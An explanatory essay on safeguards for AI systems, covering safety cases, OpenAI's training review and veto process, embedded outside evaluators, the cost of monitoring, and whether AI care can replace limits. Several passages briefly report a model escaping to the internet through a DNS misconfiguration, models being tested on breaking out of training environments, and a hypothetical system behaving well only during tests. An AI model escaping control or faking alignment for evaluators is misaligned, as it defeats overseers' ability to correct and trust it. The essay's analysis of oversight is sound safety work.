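Designers can reserve the strictest checks for actions that nobody can undo. An email program could hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a bank could delay large payments to new recipients. The delay keeps the action reversible, but it helps only if someone reviews the action before the delay ends.

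Stopping a system can do irreversible harm. If an AI system runs a hospital's ventilators or balances a power grid, switching it off suddenly could kill people. Its operators need to have and practise another way to do the work, or they will hesitate to switch the system off.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has to explain why the safeguards are enough, not just list them. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

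A safety case can also make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people responsible had widely assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

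In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

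*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail. Someone from another team has to look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

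The dissent report is a good remedy for the complacency behind the Nimrod case. The vetoes are also well designed, because any one reviewer can stop the run. But the reviewers all work for the same company, see much of the same evidence and feel the same pressure to release a product, so they may all make the same mistake.

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also treat a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it.

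### Outside evaluators and audits

Outside evaluators are under less pressure than a company's own staff to approve its products, so they may notice different things. They also need to start before the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

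In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The main terms below come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
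|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
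| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they can speak to. If the company picks the evidence, outsiders may miss the same problems its own staff miss. According to thezvi, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

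OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has secured permission to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers will at least learn what it couldn't examine.

OpenAI says the programme also supports its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A legal requirement for independent audits, like the one in Illinois, is harder for a company to abandon than a pledge, but lawmakers still have to decide who chooses the auditors and what they may see. Even good audits happen only occasionally, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional oversight doesn't give regulators the tools to step in when an agent is doing something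 dangerous.

### Foresight, cost and competition

A very capable system may foresee the limits its designers set and plan around them. This would defeat any safeguard that relies on surprise, such as a hidden test. Other safeguards can work even if the system knows how they are built, but they can have gaps. The model that reached the internet in September did so through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses.

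OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environment so that it can repair the flaws they find. These tests give much less assurance about a more capable successor, which may find flaws that they miss. Researchers are also working on ways to control models that may be trying to defeat their safeguards.

Restrictions also make AI systems slower and less useful. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers, and that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. False alarms also interrupt work. If three independent checks each wrongly block 1% of harmless actions, together they block about 3%. An agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would be stopped about 30 times, and its overseers might start approving everything without looking.

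Designers can reduce the number of false alarms by applying the strictest checks only to actions that are hard to undo. If those make up 1% of the agent's actions, the checks would produce one false alarm every three or four days instead of 30 a day. A series of apparently reversible actions might still do lasting harm, so someone has to watch the whole sequence.

OpenAI has argued that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors that don't, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It proposed requiring all developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before their systems pass agreed levels of capability, and said the first test should be how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

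Companies have some reasons to cooperate. Song and colleagues note that Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information, because an accident can hurt the whole industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. A common standard would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. It could also give every company the same blind spot, so it would work better as a minimum, with each company adding its own checks.

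### The case for relying on care

Some people, including Hinton, think that people will be safe in the long run only if AI systems care about them. On this view, limits can only delay harm, because each more capable generation of AI gets another chance to break them, whereas a system that cared about people wouldn't want to.

This may be right about the long run, but nobody can yet verify that a system cares. Developers who removed the limits now would take the risk that their training hadn't worked. OpenAI currently takes on this risk gradually. It says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. Alignment becomes more important as a model gains broader access.

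An AI system's care for people and the limits on what it can do are very different safeguards, so having both protects people much better than having only one. If one system in ten lacked care, and the limits failed against one in ten of those, only one system in 100 would be free to do harm. However, developers decide how far to loosen the limits partly by testing whether the system is aligned. If a system without care behaved well only during tests, developers could loosen its limits because of the results, and both safeguards would then fail together.
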